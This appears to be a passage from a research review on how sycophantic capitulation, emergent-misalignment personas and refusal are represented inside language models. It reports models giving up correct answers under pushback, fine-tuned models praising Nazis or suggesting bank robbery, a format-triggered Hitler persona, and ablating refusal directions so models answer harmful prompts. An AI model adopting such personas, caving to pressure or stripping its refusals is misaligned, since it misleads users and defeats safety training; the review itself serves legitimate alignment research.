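The position matters if a model partly decides whether to give in while it writes. Lee (2026) tested this in *Room to Reconsider* by limiting the length of the reply. The models answered a multiple-choice question, received the objection "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and wrote a reply before Lee read their final answer from the letter scores. OLMo-2 7B never changed its answer when it had to give a letter immediately. With up to 1,024 tokens for its reply, it gave up 19.7% of its correct answers. It opened 80% of these replies with a concession, so it often conceded in words but kept its answer.

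When the reply limit rose from 96 to 1,024 tokens, the share of correct answers that Qwen3-4B abandoned rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. The share of wrong answers it corrected also rose, from 12.3% to 43.2%, so longer replies did not simply make it more sycophantic.

Lee then trained a probe to predict, from activations at the end of the objection, whether a model would correct a wrong answer, and tested whether the probe also predicted giving up a right one. For Qwen3-4B, the AUROC was 0.59 to 0.67 with short replies, depending on the layer, and 0.41 to 0.49 with long ones. The activations did not depend on the length limit, so only what the model wrote afterwards can explain the difference. A general readiness to change the answer seems to influence both outcomes when replies are short, while the reasoning written in long replies can separate the two outcomes.

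A probe placed before the reply could therefore miss part of the process, though not necessarily all of it. Activations from before the objection helped to predict capitulation even with long replies. For Qwen3-4B, adding them to a predictor that used only the model's confidence in its first answer raised the AUROC from 0.797 to 0.841.

Aamir and Bin Adil also found usable directions before the reply in their three largest models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B replaced 17.8% of correct answers with wrong ones, and ablating the direction at every layer lowered that share to 13.0%. The same ablation had no detectable effect in Llama-3.1-8B.

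Removing one direction prevented at most about a quarter of capitulations, whereas it stopped most refusals in the models that Arditi and colleagues studied. Capitulation may be spread over more directions, but the direction may also have been poorly estimated. The estimate came from only 75 questions in Qwen2.5-7B, and each comparison mixed different styles of objection. As a result, 57.1% of the attention heads in the model's first layer passed their individual significance thresholds. Heads that early can hardly represent whether the model will give in, so they were probably responding to the wording of the objection.

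### A mechanism that chat tuning activates

In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (October 2026), Gupta, Zhang and Jin used a more restrictive format and found a much more concentrated mechanism. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as "I think the answer is B" or a fake earlier answer by the model, and read the model's choice from the scores of the answer letters. A question is a flip if the model answers it correctly without the cue but picks the suggested wrong option with it.

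Patching tests whether particular attention heads cause the flips by replacing their outputs at the end of the prompt with those from the same question without the cue. In three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, patching eight selected heads reversed 69% to 92% of the flips, while patching eight random heads reversed at most 8%. The same few heads accounted for most of the effect of four kinds of cue.

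The researchers then asked whether assistant training creates this mechanism. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B three times, each time on about 200 different generic assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading cue. On a fixed set of cued questions in chat format, the resulting models chose the suggested wrong option 86% to 94% of the time. A model trained on the full set of 939,000 examples did so 80% of the time. Patching eight heads undid 54% to 73% of the three models' flips, compared with at most 3% for random heads.

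Several findings suggest that the fine-tuning activated a mechanism that was already there:

- Base models often followed cues in plain text, before any assistant training.
- The 200 examples contained no cues, so they could not directly teach the model to follow them.
- The researchers had identified the eight heads in Meta's own chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, which shares only its base model with the newly tuned ones.
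- In another chat model built on the same base, they chose six heads involved in following cues, not all of them among the eight. They replaced the weights that control what these heads look for and what they write with the base model's weights. The model still followed the cues about as often.

A simpler possibility is that the fine-tuning mainly taught the model to answer multiple-choice questions in chat format. The untuned base model answered only about 3% of them correctly even without a cue, so a cue had few correct answers to change. An experiment without any training partly addresses this. The researchers placed eight generic exchanges before each question, either as chat turns or as the same text without chat roles. On 41 items that the base model answered correctly in both conditions, cues flipped 46% of answers with chat roles and none without them. The comparison covers only 11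 different questions, but it suggests that the chat format does more than make the questions answerable.

In this case, the format seems to determine whether the model uses an existing mechanism, rather than create a new one. The type of training data may also affect how much the behavior depends on these heads. Models tuned on 200 code examples followed the cues nearly as often, but patching the eight heads undid only 37% to 58% of their flips. Code differs from conversation in both content and format, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format.

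The heads also had much less influence outside multiple choice. On open trivia questions where the user stated a wrong belief, patching the heads restored the preference for the correct answer in 15.6% of flips in Gemma-2-2b and 7.1% in Llama-3.1-8B, while the best random sets reached 7.1% and 5.4%. When the models had to write out an option instead of giving its letter, the heads accounted for 20% and 15% of flips, well above random heads but far below the results for letters. So the mechanism is concentrated in these heads when the model answers with a letter, and other components must contribute more when it answers in words.

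### Directions from replies that say they agree

The most direct evidence about format comes from November 2026. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, compared three ways to build a direction for capitulation:

- One used pairs of replies to the same challenged question, with only the new or original answer letter in each reply.
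- Another added wording that expressed agreement or disagreement, such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake" or "I disagree; I'm confident in my previous response".
- The third compared activations before and after DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a model on preferred and rejected replies. It used conversations in which the model gave in after this training.

The researchers tested each direction at the layer where it had the most effect. The direction built from explicit agreement and disagreement gave the most control. Depending on the steering strength, the model changed between 0% and 90% of its answers after a challenge, while a random direction lowered the rate only to 43%. The replies also stayed more coherent than with the other two directions. The researchers could still extract an answer from them, and the replies did not become single letters.

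A simple model shows why the added wording might help. Let $c$ be the difference in activations between giving in and holding firm, $\ell_i$ the difference between the two answer letters in pair $i$, and $v$ the difference between agreeing and disagreeing words. The two kinds of pair then give

$$\Delta_i^{\text{letter}} = c + \ell_i, \qquad \Delta_i^{\text{verbal}} = c + v + \ell_i$$

The letters vary from question to question, so $\ell_i$ largely cancels in the average. The wording contrast $v$ points in a similar direction in every pair, so it remains. Writing out the concession may also make $c$ larger, because the model represents the concession more clearly than when it answers with a single letter.

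If $c$ is larger, the verbal direction is a better measure of the decision. If steering works mostly through $v$, it may simply make the model apologize, and a changed answer often follows an apology. The direction that Kazei found for declining factual questions similarly worked by controlling the opening words. The verbal replies were also longer. A direction built from replies with a neutral phrase of the same length would show whether the extra tokens alone improve the estimate.

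The behavioral measure counted every changed answer, including corrections of wrong ones, so at 0% the model may have become stubborn instead of more accurate. Lee found this stubbornness when steering Qwen3-4B with immediate letter answers. Where steering had the strongest effect, it lowered the rate of giving up correct answers from 6.1% to 0%, but it also lowered the rate of correcting wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%.

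### The missing training comparison

Fel and colleagues changed the replies they used to find a direction, not the replies used to train the model. Their result shows that format affects how well researchers can measure capitulation. It doesn't show whether format affects how a model learns to capitulate. None of these studies trained models on sycophantic replies that differed only in format and then compared how concentrated the behavior was inside each model.

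Such an experiment could start with one model and one set of questions, objections and wrong answers. Researchers would train separate copies to give in with a bare letter, the same apology every time, many different concessions, or a long explanation before the new answer. They would compare copies that give in equally often, and test each one with both letter answers and open replies. They would estimate directions before the reply and after the concession, then ablate one or more of these directions and patch individual attention heads.

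If Labunets's account of refusal also applies to sycophancy, removing one direction should work best in the copy that always uses the same apology. If training instead activates heads that the base model already has, as Gupta and colleagues suggest, patching those heads should work about equally well in every copy. Another copy could learn to apologize and then repeat its correct answer. Any direction it shared with the others would probably represent the apology rather than the decision to give in.

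## Personas and the format of their training examples

Research on personas comes closer to the missing experiment than research on sycophancy does, because one study trained models on the same bad content in two formats. A persona is a cluster of traits that training can switch on together. For example, a model that learns to give reckless advice may also start to lie and praise tyrants, although its training examples contained neither.

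Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behavior that appears after a model is trained on a narrow kind of bad answer. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) excludes from the term bad answers that stay within the training domain or merely reflect lost ability. It also warns that two models with the same rate of misaligned answers may be misaligned in entirely different ways.

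### Finding a persona among two million features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the persona inside GPT-4o. They generated 6,000 requests in each of eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of the model on correct or incorrect answers. The copies trained on incorrect answers misbehaved on unrelated test prompts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

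To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the model's middle layer. For each latent $i$, they compared its average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning:

$$\Delta_i = \bar a_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar a_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

The researchers steered the original GPT-4o along each of 1,000 latents with large increases and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. Steering the fine-tuned copies in the opposite direction reduced their misalignment. The researchers then read the texts that activated each latent most. The texts for the strongest latent were mostly quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the others responded to sarcasm.

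The proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people during pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice can then lower the loss by strengthening a persona that would give such advice, which also strengthens that persona's other traits.

Insecure code caused less misalignment than bad advice and activated a different mix of latents. The researchers attributed the weaker effect to how they had generated the data and to the model's tendency to answer test questions with code, which their grader does not count as misaligned. Code and advice differ in subject as well as format, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of format.

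### Bad advice rewritten as code

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (August 2026), Li, Dai and colleagues tried to change only the format of the training examples. They took three datasets that cause emergent misalignment and rewrote the bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences as programming tasks, and the insecure code as requests for advice.

In one of the aesthetic examples, a user asks what kind of music the assistant likes, and it answers that it has a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favorite kind of music, and the function returns the same sentence. In a medical example, the assistant falsely tells a blood donor that a new exercise routine rules out donating. The code version turns the donor's circumstances into input fields such as the number of weeks since the routine began.

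The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models the standard open-ended questions from the 2025 work and counted the answers that were both misaligned and coherent. They report that training data written as advice caused more misalignment than code with the same meaning, and that changing the format lowered the rate by 52.5% on average.

The rewriting changed more than the format. In one insecure-code example, the assistant silently writes a faulty check on web addresses. In the advice version, it says that the flaw is fine and that fixing it would be "unnecessary fussiness". Defending the flaw could reveal more of a careless or malicious character than the code does. The aesthetic example is a cleaner comparison because the sentence itself is identical.

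### What the misalignment directions have in common

Li, Dai and colleagues also asked whether models trained in different formats represent misalignment along the same direction. They computed a difference-in-means direction for misalignment from each fine-tuned model, then took the cosine similarity between two models' directions at every layer. Each comparison was between two separately fine-tuned copies of the same model, either Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct or Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct.

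| Model | Training data of the two copies | Average cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Medical advice, aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, medical code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, aesthetic code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |
| Olmo | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
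| Olmo | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |

In Qwen, the direction for bad medical advice was more similar to the direction for odd tastes in music than to the direction for the code version of bad medical advice. Format mattered more than subject in this comparison. The two medical directions still had a similarity of 0.46, far above the near-zero similarity of unrelated directions.

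It is tempting to read 0.46 as a shared persona plus different wording. Suppose each direction is a sum of perpendicular parts for persona, format and topic, with shares $P$, $F$ and $T$ of its squared length. Medical advice and medical code share the persona and the topic, while medical advice and aesthetic preferences share the persona and the format:

$$P + T = 0.46, \qquad P + F = 0.80, \qquad P + F + T = 1$$

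The persona's share is then $P = 0.26$, so medical advice and aesthetic code, which share only the persona, should have a cosine of 0.26. The measured value is −0.12, and it is negative at every layer, so this simple picture is wrong. Format may change the direction in a way that depends on the content, or the estimate for aesthetic code may be poor because a model that seldom misbehaves provides few misaligned answers to average. The ranges show variation between layers, not between training runs. Training two copies on the same data with different random seeds and comparing their directions would help measure the variation between runs.

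The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction lowered this rate to 1.30%, but ablating the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%. The two directions are almost perpendicular, so the second ablation left the medical model's own direction nearly intact. It may have removed something that suppressed misaligned answers. However, the two datasets differ in both subject and format, and the researchers did not report the same test for medical advice and medical code.

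### A weaker persona or a hidden one

A lower rate of misaligned answers could mean that the persona is weaker, or that the test questions no longer bring it out. The standard questions are conversational, so they resemble advice data more than programming tasks.

Results from the same study suggest that resemblance matters. Li, Dai and colleagues measured how far each test prompt was from the training prompts in the original model's activations:

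$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(h(x),\, \mu_{\text{train}}\big)$$

Here $\mu_{\text{train}}$ is the average activation over the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave less harmful answers to more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This correlation overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the result from the best layer.

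Dubiński and colleagues tested the effect of format more directly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. The rate rose to 22.3% on the same questions when a system prompt told the model to write its answers as Python strings. For a model trained only on insecure code, the rate rose from about 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. The code versions in Li, Dai and colleagues' study may therefore have produced a persona that appears mainly in code.

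A format can even trigger a persona. In another experiment that Dubiński and colleagues describe, GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions included an instruction to put the answer between a start marker and an end marker. When asked its name, the trained model normally identified itself as ChatGPT, but when the question included that formatting instruction, it identified itself as Hitler in 31% of responses.

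The task a response performs also matters. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, combined three topics with four tasks: advice, tutoring, critique and summarization. They fine-tuned models on bad answers from one combination at a time and tested them on all twelve. Misalignment spread more readily to new topics than to new tasks. But good answers from almost any combination brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it, so the misalignment learned from different tasks probably has something in common. The tasks also differ in more than format, since a summary leaves less room for harm than advice does.

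These results also complicate Li, Dai and colleagues' conclusion that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. Their evidence is that models instructed to be evil, without fine-tuning, showed almost no average relation between distance and harmfulness. But the results for these models varied widely, and in Olmo the correlation was −0.66, about the same as after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could also attach a broad persona to prompts that resemble the training data, in which case harmfulness would fall with distance even though the persona was general.

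Written reasoning in the training data may also weaken a persona. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under a system prompt that asked for wrong answers. After training on plain answers, 18.4% of the model's replies to unrelated questions under the same prompt were misaligned. When the training answers came from a model that had reasoned first, the rate was 3.1% with the reasoning included and 6.3% with the reasoning removed but its empty markers kept. Most of the drop occurred even without the reasoning, so it may come from the markers or from differences in the answers.

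### How concentrated is a persona?

All these comparisons concern how strongly a persona appears, or when. The cosine similarity between two models doesn't show how many directions the persona depends on in either model. Bad advice and its code version could each produce a persona that depends on a single direction, even if that direction differs between the two.

The evidence on concentration comes from other studies, mostly of advice data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model's activations toward a misalignment direction. Then they replaced the outputs of the top five heads with those of the original model.

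| Training data | Misaligned, unaltered (%) | Five top heads replaced (%) | Five random heads replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports advice | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The same three attention heads were in the top five for all three models, so the behavior is fairly concentrated in a few components, though less so after medical training. The test used only nine prompts. Repeating it on a model trained on the same advice written as code would show whether format changes how concentrated the behavior is.

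Results for features are less consistent. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the OpenAI method on four open models. Steering Gemma 3 27B along one feature made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering along the best feature made only 16% of answers misaligned, less than training on bad advice did. Subtracting the strongest features did not reliably correct the misaligned versions of Qwen and Gemma 2, although subtracting other features worked better. Steering along one direction can therefore be enough to produce a persona, even if the persona does not depend on that direction.

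The ten latents in GPT-4o are also an unreliable count of the persona's controls. The OpenAI researchers selected them by testing one latent at a time, and the latents' directions overlap. All ten could influence a single control, or the persona could also depend on other latents that have little effect alone.

### Web pages and model-written answers

If personas come from pretraining, the text a model learned them from might also activate them. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated their persona features. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of coercive control, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

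They turned these documents into training data in two ways, both of which paired a user prompt with a response. For the human-written version, a language model wrote a prompt to fit each document, and GPT-4o-mini cleaned up the document while preserving its content and tone. For the synthetic version, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new question and answer, using the document only as inspiration.

The human-written version did not produce clear emergent misalignment. Its strongest result was 4.58% misaligned answers in Gemma 3 27B, with 32.08% of answers incoherent. The synthetic version produced 10.42% misaligned answers in the same model, with 9.58% incoherent. Synthetic pairs based on random documents produced 3.96% misaligned answers, so the topic also contributes.

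The gap looks larger than it is because incoherent answers can't count as misaligned. Among coherent answers, about 7% are misaligned for the human-written version and 12% for the synthetic one. Each rate comes from only 240 answers.

Vetter and colleagues conclude that the topic alone is not enough, and that either the instruction-and-response format or the phrasing of model-written text must matter. The human-written examples also had prompts, so placing a question before the text isn't enough, but their responses read like web pages rather than an assistant's answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote the synthetic responses from scratch, so they differed in form, phrasing and some of their content. To separate these influences, people could write direct answers on the same topics.

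### A trace on unrelated text

A persona might also be hard to separate from its training format inside the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025), which found traces of cake-baking data in a model's activations on unrelated web text, also included six emergently misaligned models. Steering with the average shift in activations made a model's text resemble the training data in both format and content. A model trained on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke by pitching high-growth stocks. The cake model's reply began like the title of a technical document.

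The shift can therefore contain the topic and the format, and results from another model in the study suggest that it can also contain a persona trait. This model acquired a preference for cats after training on number sequences generated by a model that already had that preference. Steering with its shift produced text about cats, although the training data contained no prose and no mention of cats.

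For misaligned models, the evidence is mixed. The researchers gave a language model the results of these analyses and asked it to infer what the fine-tuning had taught, without letting it query the fine-tuned models. It detected bad training data or abnormal behavior in three of the six. The financial example also can't separate a reckless persona from the topic of investing, because the training data always combined them. The datasets of Li, Dai and colleagues could help isolate the persona. If the shift from medical code made a model write functions, and the shift from medical advice made it write confident recommendations, the part the two shifts share would be a better candidate for the persona.

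Mixing in other data weakened the trace, but the researchers tested this on models trained on false facts, not on misaligned ones. When the training documents were mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text, the language model could no longer reliably name even the general topic. In Llama 3.2 1B, one unrelated document for every ten was enough to remove the trace, though the model also learned the false facts less well.

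The absence of a trace doesn't mean that the persona is gone. Fine-tuning could change the activations on a prompt $x$ by

$$\delta(x) = \delta_0 + g(x)\,\delta_1$$

where $g(x)$ is near 1 for prompts that resemble the training data and near 0 for others. Unrelated web text reveals only $\delta_0$. The mixture of insecure code and ordinary chat that Dubiński and colleagues used may have removed most of $\delta_0$ and left $\delta_1$, which would explain why the misalignment returned when they asked for Python strings.

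### When a probe reads style

Training a model on a character's answers can also teach it the character's style without the character's habits. Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, tried to train habits such as checking one's work and admitting uncertainty into models with 0.6 to 2.3 billion parameters. One model learned phrases like "let me reconsider" but recovered from its mistakes in only 7.5% of cases, down from 10.5% before training. A model trained on another dataset, in which 89% of the example responses were essays, answered coding questions with essays about code.

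Sadasivan then tried probes on models without this training. The probes read the last-layer activation at the final token of an answer to a cooking question. For Gemma 4 E2B, a probe for factual correctness had an AUROC of 0.683 in cross-validation on 100 answers, but only 0.516 on 193 new ones. Probes for four habits, including hedging and self-checking, had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.52 on new answers, no better than guessing.

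Sadasivan concludes that the final token encodes "stylistic closure", meaning that the model has finished a long, confident answer, whether or not the answer is right. This is an interpretation, because the probes' failure doesn't show what the activation encodes. The result also covers only small models, linear probes and one subject. Still, it suggests a risk in looking for a persona at the end of its answers, where a consistent format may be easier to detect than the trait.

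Style alone can have its own direction. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, subtracted the average activations of base models from those of their chat versions while both continued the same human-written texts. Ablating the resulting direction lowered an AI detector's flag rate by 73 to 98 percentage points in 8 of 11 chat models, but by less than 6 points in OLMo-3-7B and Tülu-3-8B. The same style may therefore be less concentrated in some models than in others. A direction computed from finished answers can also pick up style, and Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that theirs may encode it along with misalignment.

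## Pretraining, model size and architecture as other causes

Ablating one direction removed most of the AI-like style from eight of the chat models Anand and colleagues tested but hardly affected two others. The models may have learned from differently formatted examples, but they also differ in pretraining and, in some cases, in size and architecture. Each possible cause would produce a different pattern. If pretraining is responsible, models built on the same base should resemble each other regardless of fine-tuning format. If size is responsible, the style's concentration in one direction should change steadily with size within a model family. If architecture is responsible, models with different architectures should differ even when trained on the same data. If the measurement is at fault, the differences should disappear once researchers find a suitable direction for each model.

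### What the base model already has

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction separating true statements from false ones hardly changed, and the base model's direction steered the fine-tuned models about as well as their own did. The refusal direction did change. The table shows how often two fine-tuned versions, Tülu 3's supervised version and Meta's Instruct model, refused harmful requests after the researchers removed different directions.

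| Direction removed | Tülu 3 supervised (%) | Meta Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 98 |
| The model's own | 79 | 1 |
| Tülu 3's | 79 | 36 |
| The base model's | 99 | 95 |

The base model's direction is a weak test of what pretraining contributes, because removing it only reduced the base model's own refusals from 21% of the requests to 17%. Adding it to harmless prompts had more effect. The Tülu model then refused 85% of them, though the Instruct model refused only 8%.

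Du and colleagues conclude that refusal directions from base models transfer poorly to chat models, but one of their results is an exception. In Qwen-1.5-0.5B, removing the base model's direction lowered the chat model's refusals from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached by removing the chat model's own direction. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the base model's direction lowered refusals only from 98% to 87%. So refusal training seems to reuse more from the base model in some models than in others.

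The 36% in the table comes from two models that different organizations fine-tuned from the same base model. The direction from one largely worked in the other. The shared base model could explain this, but so could the fact that both models often begin refusals with "I".

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed OLMo-3-7B through its training stages. Three directions that distinguish moral from neutral text had settled by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning rotated them to a cosine similarity of 0.757 with their earlier orientations, and later stages did not rotate them further. The refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the base model. That is about twice what chance would usually produce, so the base model had a weak precursor at most.

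Refusal training may still draw on a compact representation in the base model. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between 42 matched pairs of requests, copying one moral direction and then adding others. Each added direction increased the effect on the model's moral judgments, but the effect on refusal leveled off after a single direction for harm. If refusals in every format start from that harm signal, varied wording could spread out the later steps but leave the first one concentrated. However, about three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside these moral directions, and the experiment covered only one model.

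Pretraining can also supply the mechanism itself, as with the cue-following attention heads that Gupta and colleagues traced to a base model.

### The same refusals on different base models

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) held the format fixed and varied the base model. They used three base models with one billion parameters each, pretrained on the same data but with different random starting weights and data order. They ran the same safety training on each model four times, changing only the order of the examples.

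Refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.947 between models with the same base, compared with −0.021 between models with different bases. The random details of pretraining were therefore enough to make the directions nearly perpendicular, even though the training data and the format of the refusals were identical.

Models with perpendicular directions can still refuse in the same way, because two networks can arrange their activations identically but in rotated coordinates. To test this, the researchers fitted a rotation between pairs of models from their activations on the same text. Removing a direction taken from another base model had almost no effect on refusal without the rotation, but with it had on average 90% of the effect of removing the model's own direction.

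A rotation $R$ satisfies $R^\top R = I$, so it leaves all the singular values of a matrix $M$ unchanged, and

$$\mathrm{sr}(MR) = \mathrm{sr}(M)$$

Two models related in this way can have entirely different refusal directions and the same stable rank, so a low cosine between models from different pretraining runs isn't evidence about format. This problem doesn't affect Li, Dai and colleagues' persona comparisons, because the models in each pair started from the same weights.

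Pretraining can also affect how well refusals survive later training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, trained branches of an early OLMo-2-1B checkpoint that differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining, about 1% of the total up to that point. After identical supervised fine-tuning, a branch that ended on safety text refused about as often as one that ended on web text. The same preference training then lowered refusal by 24.0 percentage points in the safety branch and 32.2 in the web branch. The safety text had this effect only if it came last, and the effect nearly vanished when the safety text was a much smaller fraction of pretraining. Lu and colleagues measured only behavior, so their results don't show whether the branches represented refusal differently.

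### Does refusal spread out in larger models?

In July 2026, Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, reported that removing one direction was enough in smaller Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. The method trains a nonlinear classifier $f$ to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts and finds the directions along which its output changes most. These are the leading eigenvectors of

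$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^\top$$

The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers after the removal of a difference-in-means direction, or of one, three or five of these eigenvectors.

| Model | Unaltered (%) | Difference in means (%) | One eigenvector (%) | Three (%) | Five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 80 | 73 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | 51 | 52 | 83 | 92 |
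| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 7 | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 65 | 77 | 75 | 96 |

The Qwen3-8B results fit the idea that refusal depends on several directions, because removing more of them suppressed refusals much better. The Qwen3-14B results fit less well. Even removing five directions left most of its refusals in place, and the edits lowered its MMLU score, so the method may have missed the directions that matter.

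Size can't be the whole explanation either, because removing one direction worked well in Qwen2.5-7B, which is nearly as large as Qwen3-8B. Unlike Qwen2.5-7B, the Qwen3 models write out reasoning before they answer. If larger reasoning models rely more on that text, removing directions would become less effective with size even if the activations were no more distributed.

Informal experiments on Llama models showed the opposite trend. With the best single direction removed, Llama-3.1-8B scored about 80% for compliance with 100 harmful prompts, while Llama-3.2-3B scored 15% and Llama-3.2-1B scored 21%. Removing four directions together raised Llama-3.2-1B's score only to 36%. The two smaller models come from a later release, so they differ from the 8B model in training as well as size.

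The two sets of results also come from different methods:

- **Choice of layer.** Winninger chose layers by how accurately the classifier recognized harmful prompts, whereas the Llama experiments chose the direction that worked best when removed. A layer that is easy to read need not be one that controls refusal.
- **Prompts.** The Qwen prompts were in English, French, Chinese and Japanese. The Llama prompts also came in closely matched pairs, but their examples are in English.
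- **Strength of removal.** Winninger removed the first eigenvector completely and the others only in proportion to their eigenvalues. An eigenvector with a fifth of the largest eigenvalue lost only a fifth of its contribution.
- **Compression.** The Qwen models ran with weights compressed to 4 bits.

Removing random directions left refusal unchanged in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, but raised harmful answers in the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, from 22% to 45%. Refusal may therefore look concentrated in that model partly because the model is easily disrupted. Arditi and colleagues had also disabled refusal with one direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters, so the evidence doesn't yet support a general trend with size.

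### Models without attention

Architecture could matter because attention determines how information about the request reaches the end of the prompt. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested models that carry this information in other ways. One of them, Falcon-Mamba-7B, has no attention heads and updates a running state at each token.

Researchers rotated a refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B into Falcon-Mamba's activation space and removed it there. This increased harmful answers about as much as removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction, and much more than removing a random one. A single direction can therefore strongly control refusal even in a model without attention.

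However, to induce refusals, they had to estimate that direction from what a layer writes, before the model adds it to the residual stream. Directions taken from the residual stream itself tended to produce broken text. A researcher who used only residual-stream directions might wrongly conclude that Falcon-Mamba has no controlling direction. Bosco and Srinivasan report the same problem in two transformers. But Arditi and colleagues had induced refusals with directions from the residual stream, so the difference may depend on details such as layer and strength.

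Transformers also differ from one another. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) removed the refusal direction from the outputs of individual attention and MLP blocks. They looked for a small set of blocks where removing the direction had most of the effect of removing it from the residual stream, then tested the remaining blocks.

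| Model | Blocks in the set (%) | Effect preserved (%) | Harmful answers using only the other blocks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.1 | 88.3 | 1.6 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 37.9 | 96.5 | 3.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 (24B) | 28.6 | 100.5 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.2 | 90.9 | 34.6 |

Whether refusal is more concentrated in Gemma or in Qwen depends on the measure. Qwen requires intervention on a smaller share of its blocks, but intervening on the remaining blocks also works to some extent, so refusal is more redundant in Qwen. Siu and colleagues leave open whether architecture, training or size explains this difference. Redundancy does not simply increase with size, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen shows more of it than the 24-billion-parameter Mistral.

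### When one direction looks like many

Chang and colleagues' twelve models also show how much the choice of layer and token matters. The researchers ablated each model's refusal direction twice, once at a layer and token chosen for that model and once at a layer and token fixed for all twelve. Before ablation, the models failed to refuse 22% to 30% of plainly harmful requests. The table gives the range after ablation for the four models built on each base.

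| Base model | Layer and token chosen per model (%) | Same layer and token for all (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 95–97 | 43–51 |
| Second | 80–98 | 92–95 |
| Third | 88–98 | 90–95 |

Refusal in the first group looks only partly dependent on one direction when the layer and token are fixed, but it looks as dependent as in the others when they are chosen separately for each model. To find directions for the first group, the researchers had to drop their limit on side effects, though almost all the answers remained coherent. Choosing separately isn't always better, since the 80% comes from a model in which the fixed layer and token gave 95%.

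Directions can also change from layer to layer. Suppose refusal lies along $(1, 0)$ in one layer and $(0, 1)$ in the next. Each layer has a single refusal direction, but removing $(1, 0)$ from both layers leaves the second layer's refusal signal intact. A researcher who pools the two layers would count two directions. This may have happened in the small Llama models, where directions from distant layers had little in common and the four directions removed together came from four neighboring layers.

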